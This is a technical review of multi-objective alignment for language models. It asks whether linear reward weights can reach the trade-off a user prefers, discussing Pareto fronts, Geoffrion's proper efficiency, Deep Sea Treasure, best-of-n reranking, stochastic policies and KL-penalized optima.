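# Whether a linear weight vector can reach the trade-off a user prefers

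## Rewards, weights and the user's utility

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model on several scored qualities at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, so that users or developers can choose afterwards how much each quality should count. The usual control is a set of linear weights, one number per quality. The training algorithm multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and makes responses with a high total more likely. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trace this idea, which is older than language models, to multi-objective optimization and to multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from several reward signals.

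Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) warn in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted sum is simple to implement but may fail to capture the behaviour people intend. But Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) proved in *Panacea* that training on weighted sums can recover every efficient trade-off, under assumptions they consider easy to satisfy. Both claims can be true because they rest on different assumptions about what a model may do and what a user wants.

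Suppose a user wants an assistant that is both thorough and brief. She has in mind a two-paragraph answer that covers the main points, and she leaves the interface's slider midway between "thorough" and "brief". The slider position is only a pair of numbers, (0.5, 0.5), and there are several steps between those numbers and the text on her screen.

### The basic terms

An objective is one scored quality of a response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward vector lists all the scores:

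$$\mathbf{r}(x,y) = (r_1(x,y), \dots, r_m(x,y)).$$

The scores often come from reward models, which are networks that developers train on human comparisons between responses. Some come from a formula, such as a count of the words that a summary shares with a reference text. Higher is always better here, so a score for something undesirable enters with its sign reversed. Karouzos and Aletras (2026) do this in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* to turn a score for predicted harm into one for harmlessness.

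A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each response to each prompt, and a language model is a policy in this sense. Its performance on objective $i$ is the average score over prompts and responses:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r_i(x,y)].$$

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the outcomes that no achievable policy dominates:

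$$\mathrm{PF} = \{\mathbf{J}(\pi) : \text{no } \pi' \text{ has } J_i(\pi') \ge J_i(\pi) \text{ for all } i \text{ and } J_k(\pi') > J_k(\pi) \text{ for some } k\}.$$

On the front, a gain in one objective always costs something in another.

Suppose a policy must always give the same one of three possible responses to a prompt. The responses are scored for thoroughness and brevity: a long essay A = (1, 0), a two-paragraph answer B = (0.4, 0.4) and a one-line reply C = (0, 1). All three lie on the front, since B is briefer than A and more thorough than C. A fourth response scored (0.3, 0.3) would not, because B scores higher on both.

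Dominance cannot rank A, B and C against each other. For that one needs a scalarization, any function $f: \mathbb{R}^m \to \mathbb{R}$ that turns a vector of scores into one number to be maximized. Linear weights give the most common one:

$$f_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i = 1.$$

With weights (0.7, 0.3) the essay scores 0.7, the two-paragraph answer 0.4 and the one-line reply 0.3, so the essay wins. A point on the front is supported if it wins for at least one weight vector.

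Linear weights are popular in large part because they are convenient. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) point out that a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums. An engineer can therefore apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and pass the result to any ordinary single-reward algorithm. As an example of a truly linear case, they give a mine whose minerals sell at market prices, where the weights are the prices and the weighted sum is the revenue.

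The mine example also shows that a weight is an exchange rate between units of reward. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 make one unit of the first reward worth three units of the second. A user setting these weights with a slider could easily misread them as meaning that the response will contain three times as much of the first quality as of the second.

### Starting from what the user values

The front matters because some user will want a point on it. Multi-objective reinforcement learning represents a user's preferences with a utility function $u$, which maps each reward vector to how much that user values it. A user who judges a response by the lower of its two rewards has $u(\mathbf{v}) = \min(v_1, v_2)$. Her utility is 0 for both the essay and the one-line reply and 0.4 for the two-paragraph answer, B, so she prefers B.

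Roijers and colleagues built their survey on this idea and called it the utility-based approach. They assume that somebody always reduces the vector of outcomes to a single judgement before a policy is used, even if only in the user's head. The policies worth computing then depend on what the designers know about $u$ and which kinds of policy they allow. The older axiomatic approach instead assumes that the whole Pareto front is the solution.

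If the designers know that $u$ is linear, they can discard every policy that no weight vector selects. If they know only that more of each reward is better, and they require deterministic policies, they may need the entire Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues use the mining example again to show the risk of assuming linearity without checking. One site yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third yields both in smaller quantities. The owner prefers the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but there may be no prices for the two minerals at which that site earns the most. In that case her utility is not linear, and a method that offers her only the sites that maximize some weighted sum will leave out the one she wants.

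Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) turned the approach into a procedure in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Designers collect what they can about the user's utility and decide which policies are acceptable. Patients, for example, would probably object to a policy that picks their medicine at random. Designers then use both to derive the set of solutions they need, choose an algorithm that produces it, and give the user a way to pick from the result.

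Hayes and colleagues contrast this with common practice, in which an engineer adjusts a single combined reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. They object that the engineer sees only a few of the possible combinations and makes trade-offs that someone else should make. Two studies of a wet clutch, a part that has to engage quickly and smoothly, support the first objection. The earlier study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The later one compared several utility functions and found better policies. This is only one application, but it shows that an acceptable policy can be much worse than others that were available.

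*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the utility-based approach requires a utility function that is known in advance and can be written in closed form. This is a fair objection to algorithms that train on a fixed family of utility functions, such as the linear ones set by a slider. It is less fair to the approach as Roijers and colleagues stated it, because they include a decision-support scenario in which nobody ever writes $u$ down. For example, a city might be unable to put a number on the beautiful view that a new train line would spoil, but its council can still look at several finished plans and choose one.

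### How language models take weights

Most weight-steered language models share one training objective. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, write it in a general form whose usual version is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i J_i(\pi) \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, normally the model before this round of training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each weight vector defines a separate problem of this form, and methods differ mainly in how they get from these problems to a model that a user can adjust.

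The direct approach is to train a separate model for each weight vector. This optimizes each trade-off explicitly, but a user can choose only from the weight vectors that already have a trained model. Small changes in preference can require quite different models, so the weight vectors must be closely spaced, and training and storing a model for each one soon becomes impractical.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheaper route. They train one copy of the model per reward, all from the same starting point, and then average the parameters of the copies:

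$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \theta_i.$$

Two training runs thus give a continuous range of models for two rewards. This works only if the averaged networks still perform well, which is not at all obvious because networks are non-linear. Rame and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-7b, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and found that the averaged models scored above a straight line between the two specialists' scores. They also compared the resulting front with the front from separate runs by measuring the area each left uncovered below an ideal point (smaller is better). Averaging did about as well with a fraction of the training, leaving 0.367 against 0.340 on news summaries and 1.176 against 1.186 on summaries of Reddit posts.

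Rame and colleagues guarantee only that some $\lambda$ is best for the user, assuming that the averaged models cover the Pareto front and that the user's own reward is a linear combination of the training rewards. The coefficient $\lambda$ mixes parameters, whereas a weight $w$ mixes rewards, and the guarantee does not imply that the two are equal. They report that setting $\lambda$ equal to $w$ works in practice, or that one can tune $\lambda$ on sample prompts.

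By 2024 several groups were training a single model that takes the weight vector as an input. Panacea adds small trainable matrices, known as low-rank adapters, to the frozen layers of a model and inserts the weight vector into them as singular values, which set how strongly each direction of change acts. At every training step the algorithm draws a random weight vector and improves the model for that vector. The theorem of Zhong and colleagues applies to this design and assumes that the model can reach the optimum for every weight vector and can represent every probability distribution over responses.

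Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, combined parameter averaging with training across many weights. Their model keeps one set of adjustable parameters per reward and mixes the sets according to the weights, as rewarded soups does, but it is also trained with these mixtures. In tests with three rewards for news summaries, rewarded soups did better at the extreme weights, where each specialist had been trained on only one reward. The fullest version of the new method consistently did better at intermediate weights, which are the ones that matter to a user near the middle of the slider.

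Work since then has mostly refined these designs. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small value model for each objective, then combine the value models during generation using the user's weights. Lee and colleagues write the weights into the prompt in plain words, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They found that training near equal weights was enough for harmlessness against helpfulness but made the front collapse for humour against helpfulness, so their algorithm keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the current model performs worst. It took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of what it takes to train one model per weight vector.

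It is still unclear whether putting the weights in the prompt works well. Karouzos and Aletras instead mix one adapter per objective, and they measured how far the average scores moved as the weight went from one end of its range to the other. With mixed adapters on Qwen3.5-9B, helpfulness moved by 1.93 points and harmlessness by 1.98. With the weights in the prompt, the same scores moved by only 0.30 and 0.38. However, the prompt-based model they tested was their own adaptation of an earlier method, and they did not test the method by Lee and colleagues.

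### Where the preferred point can be lost

The user has to state her weights before she sees what they do. Roijers and colleagues note that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing between real alternatives. Kim and colleagues describe a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, enters (0.75, 0.25) and gets a model that behaves differently from what she intended. They suggest offering a small menu of finished models, chosen so that for every weight vector at least one of them is nearly optimal. A menu makes the choice more concrete, but its models are chosen by their weighted sums. It may therefore not contain a model close to the one a user with nonlinear utility would like best.

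The effect of the user's weights depends on the scale of the rewards. If developers score brevity from 0 to 10 and thoroughness from 0 to 1, equal weights favour brevity ten to one. Karouzos and Aletras reduce this effect by standardizing each reward within a group of sampled responses. They acknowledge that training therefore need not optimize any fixed weighted sum of the original rewards.

Even with well-chosen weights and well-scaled rewards, the optimizer may miss the trade-off the user prefers. That trade-off may not maximize the weighted sum for any weights, as with the mixed mining site, or training may fail to reach it. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a toy task in which a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and one objective dominated the results. They count this as a failure to follow the user's preferences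 because they expect the rewards to be in proportion to the weights. That expectation is closer to a request for target levels, and a policy that maximizes the weighted sum perfectly can still fail to meet it. The test does show that users who read the slider settings as proportions would get results far from what they expected.

The last loss can occur during evaluation, because developers usually report average scores while the user reads one response at a time. Hayes and colleagues distinguish the utility of the average reward vector, the scalarized expected return (SER), from the average utility of single outcomes, the expected scalarized return (ESR). The two can differ sharply when the utility function is non-linear. A model that writes the essay half the time and the one-line reply the other half averages 0.5 on both thoroughness and brevity, but it never produces the two paragraphs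 the user wanted.

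## Which points a weighted sum can select

A drawing with one reward on each axis shows which points a weight vector can select. Put thoroughness on the horizontal axis and brevity on the vertical one, with weight $w$ on thoroughness. All points with the same weighted sum $c$ lie on a straight line,

$$w v_1 + (1-w) v_2 = c,$$

with slope $-w/(1-w)$. A larger $c$ moves the line up and to the right without turning it. Maximizing the weighted sum means pushing the line outwards until it is about to leave the achievable set, and the last point it touches wins. Changing $w$ tilts the line, so it may touch the set somewhere else.

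In the three-response example, the essay A = (1, 0) scores $w$ and the one-line reply C = (0, 1) scores $1-w$. The two-paragraph answer B = (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4 whatever the weight. But

$$\max(w,\, 1-w) \;\ge\; 0.5 \;>\; 0.4,$$

so A or C always beats B, although neither of them dominates it. In the drawing, B lies below the line that joins A and C, and whichever way the sliding line tilts, it reaches A or C after it has passed B. That makes B an unsupported point of the Pareto front.

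Comparing exchange rates gives the same result. Switching from B to A gains 0.6 of thoroughness and loses 0.4 of brevity, so a user who turns it down must value brevity at least 1.5 times as much as thoroughness. Switching from B to C trades thoroughness for brevity, and a user who turns it down must value thoroughness at least 1.5 times as much as brevity. The user who judges a response by its lower score turns down both switches, but no pair of weights meets both conditions.

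Whether a weighted sum selects B depends on the other points as well as on B's own scores. If B were at (0.5, 0.5), it would tie with A and C at equal weights and would not be selected at any other weights. If it were at (0.6, 0.6), it would be selected for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

With three or more rewards, comparing a point with the lines between pairs of rivals is not enough to tell whether a weighted sum can select it. Suppose three specialists each score 1 on a different reward and 0 on the others, and a balanced response scores (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). No point on a line between two specialists dominates the balanced response, but no weighted sum selects it, because it lies below the triangle that the three specialists span. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the balanced response has a weighted score of 0.3, while the specialist in the most heavily weighted reward has a score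 of at least 1/3.

### What convexity guarantees

A point that maximizes a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is always Pareto-optimal, because any point that was at least as good on every reward and better on one would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, a dominated point can tie for the maximum. With weights (1, 0), for example, responses scored (1, 0) and (1, 0.3) tie, although the second dominates the first.

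The converse, that every Pareto-optimal point wins for some weights, needs further conditions. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, a RAND memorandum that appeared as a journal article the next year, worked out a standard set of them. He first excluded points at which a user could gain a great deal on one objective for almost no loss on the others. A Pareto-optimal option $x^0$ is properly efficient if there is a finite number $M$ such that any option $x$ that improves some objective $f_i$ worsens some other objective $f_j$ with

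$$\frac{f_i(x) - f_i(x^0)}{f_j(x^0) - f_j(x)} \le M.$$

His first theorem is that every option that maximizes a sum with strictly positive weights is properly efficient. In the proof, the value of $M$ for two objectives is the larger weight divided by the smaller. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, no alternative to the selected option can gain more than about 2.3 units of one reward for each unit it loses of the other.

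The second theorem gives the converse under two assumptions. The set of options must be convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its members, and each objective must be concave, meaning its graph never dips below the line segment between any two of its points. Then an option is properly efficient if and only if it maximizes the weighted sum for some strictly positive weights. Geoffrion proved this by writing proper efficiency as several systems of inequalities that have no solution. For concave functions, the lack of a solution guarantees that each system has a set of multipliers, and adding these sets together gives the weights.

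B meets the definition of proper efficiency with $M = 1.5$, so the problem in the three-response example is that the set of options is not convex, because it contains nothing halfway between the essay and the one-line reply. Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. If B scored (0.6, 0.6), all three responses would be supported, even though the set would still not be convex.

The improperly efficient points matter less in practice. On a front shaped like a quarter circle, a weighted sum selects the end point (1, 0) only when the weights are exactly (1, 0), because a tiny step away from that point gains far more of the second reward than it loses of the first. Positive weights can still select points arbitrarily close to it. Geoffrion showed that the same holds whenever the objectives are continuous and concave and the set of options is closed and convex.

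Machine-learning papers often rely on both directions. In *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025) train one network to edit others so that they meet requirements such as fairness or smaller size. They minimize a weighted sum of the change in behaviour and the violation of the requirement. They note that the solutions are guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal and assume that some weight reaches every Pareto-optimal solution. The guarantee follows from the positive weight alone. The assumption is much stronger for neural networks, because their objectives are generally not convex in their parameters, and one of the requirements here is a count of connections.

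Even on a convex front, weights are an awkward way to select a particular point. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for the already well-known failure on non-convex fronts and explained why evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced points. Where the sliding line touches a smooth front, the two have the same slope. The weights therefore fix the slope of the front at the chosen point, and where that point lies depends on how the front curves. For the front $v_2 = 1 - v_1^2$, the slope is $-2v_1$. To get the evenly spaced values $v_1 = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1$, a user must set $w$ to about 0, 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67. Every weight above 0.67 also selects the last point.

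### Deep Sea Treasure

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues brought the geometrical problem into reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008). They argued that scalarization has fundamental limitations for finding Pareto-optimal policies, so a learning system should produce a set of policies that approximates the front. They supplied three test problems with known fronts, so researchers can check what an algorithm has missed. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that linear weights can miss Pareto-optimal policies when policies must be deterministic, but not when they can be stochastic.

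The classic example is Deep Sea Treasure, which Vamplew and co-authors described in a later paper on benchmarks. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) sets out its rules. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid of 10 by 11 cells, 60 of which it can reach, and moves one cell at a time. Each step lowers the time objective by one point, and an episode ends when the submarine finds a treasure. The ten treasures are worth more the farther away they are. The shortest path to each treasure is Pareto-optimal, so the front has ten points.

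In the original version, the nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one step, while the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19 steps. With weight $w$ on treasure and $1-w$ on time, the farthest beats the nearest once $w$ exceeds about 0.13. A treasure in between, worth 50 and taking 14 steps, comes closest to winning at that weight, but it scores about −5.8 while the other two score about −0.7. The remaining seven treasures also lose at every weight.

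Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé ran the experiment on the original version in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with weights across the whole range, using linear scalarization and then Chebyshev scalarization, a non-linear rule that can select points like B. They measured hypervolume, the area between the points found and a reference point of 25 steps and no treasure. Linear scalarization reached 762 on average and Chebyshev scalarization reached 938.29. The two end treasures alone cover exactly 762, because the farthest contributes $6 \times 124 = 744$ and the nearest adds 18. All ten treasures would cover 1,155, so Chebyshev scalarization did not recover the whole front either.

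The shape of this front comes from the values of the treasures. Van Moffaert and colleagues describe it as entirely concave, but they attribute this instead to the fact that the best path to every treasure is Pareto-optimal. As Cassimon and colleagues point out, the treasure values vary between publications, and a 2016 paper by Mossalam and others changed them to make the problem convex. The default version in MO-Gymnasium, today's standard software library, is also convex. According to the library's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page, the default map comes from a 2019 paper by Yang and others, and its treasure rewards go no higher than 23.7. Users have to select the concave map explicitly. An algorithm that finds all ten treasures with linear weights on the default map therefore does not contradict the 2008 result.

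*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) reports similar hypervolumes on the concave map for linear scalarization, Chebyshev scalarization and Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once without using weights. Shah and Jeewa trained agents with eleven weight vectors, in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment ten times. Their reference point, which they put at 50 steps instead of 25, probably explains the apparent conflict with the geometry. Before discounting, the two end treasures alone then cover 3,862 of a possible 4,255, or 91%, compared with 66% in the earlier experiment. An algorithm can therefore miss the other eight treasures and lose less than a tenth of its score. The number of distinct solutions found, which Shah and Jeewa also recorded, is a better test of whether weights can reach the middle of the front.

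### Choosing one response from a list

Language-model developers often have to choose one candidate from a finite list, as in the submarine example. In best-of-n reranking, a model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, a program scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If the score is a weighted sum, that response must be a supported point among the $n$ candidates.

The user can still see B when the candidates that would beat it are missing from the list. Suppose the model writes A, B and C equally often, and $n = 4$. With $w = 0.7$, B beats C and loses to A, so the user sees B whenever the four candidates include B but not A, which happens 19% of the time. With $w = 0.5$, both A and C beat B, so the user sees B only when all four candidates are B, about 1% of the time. B appears least often when the slider is in the middle. It also appears less often when more candidates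 are drawn. At $n = 16$ and $w = 0.7$, the 19% falls to about 0.15%.

Filtering training data raises a similar problem. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study methods that fine-tune a model on stored responses chosen to match a user's weights. One of their two objections to choosing these responses by weighted sum is that responses with different scores can have the same sum. At equal weights, responses scored (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) all get 0.5, although they suit quite different users. Gu and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a mixture may learn conflicting patterns.

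Gu and colleagues also object that when the best stored responses form a concave front, only its end points reach the highest weighted sum, so the trade-offs in between never enter the training set. This is strictly true if the developer keeps only the top-scoring response. A developer who keeps the best thousand will probably include some intermediate responses, but only after the higher-scoring ones near the ends. The objection also depends on the front being concave, and Gu and colleagues claim only that concave fronts may arise in alignment tasks.

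Their own method uses a ray instead of a weighted sum. The ray starts at the ideal point, which combines the highest value of each reward in the data, and passes through a compromise point set by the user's weights. The method then considers the responses on or near the data's Pareto front and picks those closest to the ray. If both rewards run from 0 to 1 and the weights are equal, the ray is the diagonal from (1, 1) to (0, 0). B lies on this diagonal, while A and C are each about 0.71 away, so the method picks B.

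One weakness is that the front pools responses to different prompts, so a response to an easy prompt can dominate the best available response to a hard one and exclude it from the training set. Gu and colleagues report that their method outperforms five others on two alignment tasks. However, it also uses much less data and adds a second round of training on responses the model generates, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from dropping the weighted sum.

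## Why randomized policies change the answer

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt. If it writes the essay A half the time and the one-line reply C the other half, its average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which beats B = (0.4, 0.4) on both. So B, which is Pareto-optimal when the policy must always give the same response, is no longer Pareto-optimal if the policy may randomize and developers compare policies by their average rewards.

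No Pareto-optimal policy ever writes B. If a policy writes B with probability $p_B$, moving that probability to A and C in equal parts raises both averages by $0.1\,p_B$. The new front is the straight line from A to C. At equal weights, every point on that line has a weighted sum of 0.5 and no achievable point has more, so the whole front is supported.

The same thing happens in Deep Sea Treasure. The treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps to reach, and no linear weighting makes it the best choice. A submarine that goes to the farthest treasure in 13 out of 18 episodes and to the nearest in the other five also averages 14 steps, but it collects an average of about 90 in treasure.

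### Why the averages form a convex set

If one treats a whole response as a single choice, the argument takes one line. The average reward

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x,y)$$

is linear in the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$. A policy that uses $\pi$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi'$ otherwise therefore averages $\lambda \mathbf{J}(\pi) + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{J}(\pi')$. Every point on the line between two achievable averages is achievable, so the set is convex. In the three-response example the set is the triangle with corners A, B and C, and its upper right edge is the front.

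A deterministic policy can also fill the gap by treating prompts differently. If two prompts are equally common and each has the same three possible scores, the policy can answer the first with A and the second with C, which also averages (0.5, 0.5). With many such prompts, deterministic policies come close to every mixture. Randomization matters most when there are few prompts, or when developers look at the trade-off within a single prompt.

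Language models write one token at a time, though, and conversations have several turns, so later choices depend on earlier ones. Randomizing between two policies at each choice can then score worse than picking one at random at the start and keeping it. Suppose a model writes its answer in two halves, each either detailed or terse. Two detailed halves make the essay, which scores (1, 0), two terse halves make the short reply, which scores (0, 1), and an answer that changes style halfway scores only (0.2, 0.2). One policy always writes detailed halves and another always writes terse ones. If the model tosses a coin for each half to choose a policy, half of its answers change style and it averages (0.35, 0.35). If it tosses one coin at the start and uses the same policy for both halves, it averages (0.5, 0.5).

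*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) describes the same difference in imitation learning, where an agent copies demonstrations from several experts with different trade-offs. If training works on whole trajectories, the agent converges to the average of the experts' behaviour over time. If it works on single states, the agent converges to the average of their choices in each state.

To mix sequential policies correctly, one averages how often they do things. The state is what the policy has in front of it, such as the prompt and the text so far, and the action is what it does next. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often each state and action occur together, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

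$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, derives the convexity result from three properties of this quantity. The total reward is linear in it, because each state and action contributes its reward times its frequency:

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

The frequencies also have to balance. The time a policy spends in a state $s'$ must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow from other states:

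$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a), \qquad \mu \ge 0.$$

These conditions are linear, so if two sets of frequencies satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does as well. Finally, every set of frequencies that satisfies them belongs to an actual policy, which one recovers by dividing:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}.$$

In a state that the policy never visits, any choice will do.

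Suppose we average the frequencies of the detailed and the terse policy and recover a policy from the average. At the start, the recovered policy writes a detailed half with probability 0.5. After a detailed half, it always writes another, because only the detailed policy reaches that state. It therefore produces the same distribution of responses as choosing between the two policies with a single coin toss, without needing to store the result of the toss.

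The balance conditions are a finite list of linear equations and inequalities, so the possible frequencies form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. The average reward vectors also form a polytope, and each of its corners is the reward vector of a deterministic policy. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly shows that, for long-run averages without discounting, the front is a continuous surface of flat pieces on the boundary of a convex polytope.

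Grand-Clément's version requires every objective to share the same transition probabilities, which means that an action has the same effect on the next state under every objective. This condition holds when several reward models score the same text. It would fail if a developer's two objectives were the satisfaction of two groups of users who react differently to the same reply, because the conversation would continue differently for each group. Grand-Clément shows that policies that depend only on the current state can then produce a non-convex set. Policies that also depend on the history still produce a convex set, but finding the best policy for a given weight vector becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

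### The theorems and their assumptions

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* that the value vectors achievable by stationary policies form a convex set. A stationary policy chooses actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and an infinite horizon with discounting. Under these assumptions, any policy that is optimal for strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal, and every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some non-negative weights that are not all zero. They present this as a correction to a belief that they trace to Vamplew et al. (2008), which held that the achievable outcomes of stationary policies have irregular shapes and that weighted sums must therefore miss some of them.

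Their proof starts with changes to a policy's choice in one state, rather than with occupancy measures. They first show that such a change moves the policy's value vector along a straight line. If the policy is not optimal for any weights, even negative ones, small changes in several states together can move the vector in any direction. The straight line between any two achievable vectors therefore stays within the achievable set.

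Lu and colleagues acknowledge that convexity also follows from research on constrained decision problems going back to at least 1983. Other researchers had already proved similar results for policies that change over time and for policies that pick one deterministic policy at random. The 2023 result is useful in practice because it shows that stationary policies, the kind most reinforcement learning algorithms train, are enough for convexity.

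Qiu and colleagues prove a sharper result for episodes of fixed length with finitely many states and actions and a fixed starting state. They show that the value vectors of stochastic policies form a convex polytope (Proposition 4.1), and that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is optimal for some set of strictly positive weights (Proposition 4.2). If some weights may be zero, the policies that are optimal for some set of weights are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal ones, meaning those that no other policy beats on every reward.

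Positive weights are enough because a polytope has only finitely many flat faces, so the exchange rate along its front cannot grow without limit. On a quarter-circle front, the exchange rate does grow without limit near the end points, which is why reaching them takes a weight of exactly zero.

Grand-Clément gives a short proof that also produces the weights. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the vector of average rewards of a Pareto-optimal policy. Among achievable vectors in which no reward falls below its level in $\mathbf{R}$, $\mathbf{R}$ itself has the largest sum, because no achievable vector dominates it. Linear programming duality gives each of these constraints a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, and $\mathbf{R}$ then maximizes the weighted sum of rewards over all achievable vectors, with positive weights proportional to $1 + \lambda_i$.

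For deterministic policies, Proposition 4.2 says that positive weights still select Pareto-optimal policies, but that no weights select some of the Pareto-optimal policies. Qiu and colleagues prove this with a one-step choice among a few actions. The two-paragraph answer B is in the same situation when the policy must always give the same response. Papers that disagree about whether weights can reach the whole front are therefore often describing different sets of policies.

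Even with stochastic policies, a reachable point maximizes the weighted sum for some weight vector but need not be the only point that does. At equal weights, every mixture on the line from A to C ties for the maximum, so an algorithm may return any of them. A user who wants the even mixture can't specify it through the weights alone.

Zhong and colleagues apply this idea to language models in a theorem they prove for Panacea. They assume that the model can represent every probability distribution over responses, and the set of all such distributions is convex whatever the rewards are. If each objective includes a KL penalty, as in the reinforcement learning version of Panacea, the objectives are also concave in the response probabilities. The problem then meets the conditions of Geoffrion's theorem, even though the objectives are far from concave in the network's parameters.

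### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty also removes the ties. In the formulation by Kim and colleagues, both the rewards and the penalty are averages over prompts, so if the model can set its response probabilities freely for each prompt, one can solve the problem one prompt at a time. Write $R_{\mathbf{w}}(y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$ for the weighted reward of a response. For a fixed prompt the objective is

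$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, R_{\mathbf{w}}(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now define a candidate policy that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the weighted reward and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R_{\mathbf{w}}(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{R_{\mathbf{w}}(y')/\beta}.$$

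Substituting $R_{\mathbf{w}}(y) = \beta \log\big(Z\,\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

In the three-response example, take equal weights, $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes A, B and C equally often. The weighted rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the probabilities are proportional to $e^5$, $e^4$ and $e^5$. B gets

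$$\frac{e^4}{e^5 + e^4 + e^5} = \frac{54.6}{351.4} \approx 15.5\%,$$

and A and C get about 42.2% each. The average reward vector is about (0.484, 0.484), a little below the even mixture of A and C but well above B.

With this reference, B appears most often at equal weights, and its share falls to 4.7% at weights (0.7, 0.3). Under best-of-n reranking, B is instead rarest at equal weights. The penalty preserves some of B there because A and C both beat it by only a small margin, whereas reranking discards B however small the margin.

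The reference model can matter more than the weights. If it writes B, the two-paragraph answer, 90% of the time and A and C 5% each, the same $\beta$ and equal weights give a model that writes B about 77% of the time. A user who wants B would be fairly happy with this model, but mainly because the reference model already wrote B most of the time.

In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) prove the corresponding result for sequential decisions. They use hidden convexity, which means that a problem that is not convex in its original variables can become convex after a change of variables. Here they change to occupancy measures and maximize KL-penalized objectives, each of which is strongly concave in those measures. A strongly concave function curves downwards everywhere, so if two different optima tied, a point between them would do better. Each weight vector therefore has one optimum, and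 every Pareto-optimal point is the optimum for some weight vector. They also study how unevenly the optimum moves along the front as the weight changes.

The result for reinforcement learning assumes finitely many states and actions, and that every state is visited with at least some minimum frequency. The minimum frequency is an exploration condition, which ensures that each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy. Without it, two policies could have the same occupancy measure because they differ only in a state that neither visits.

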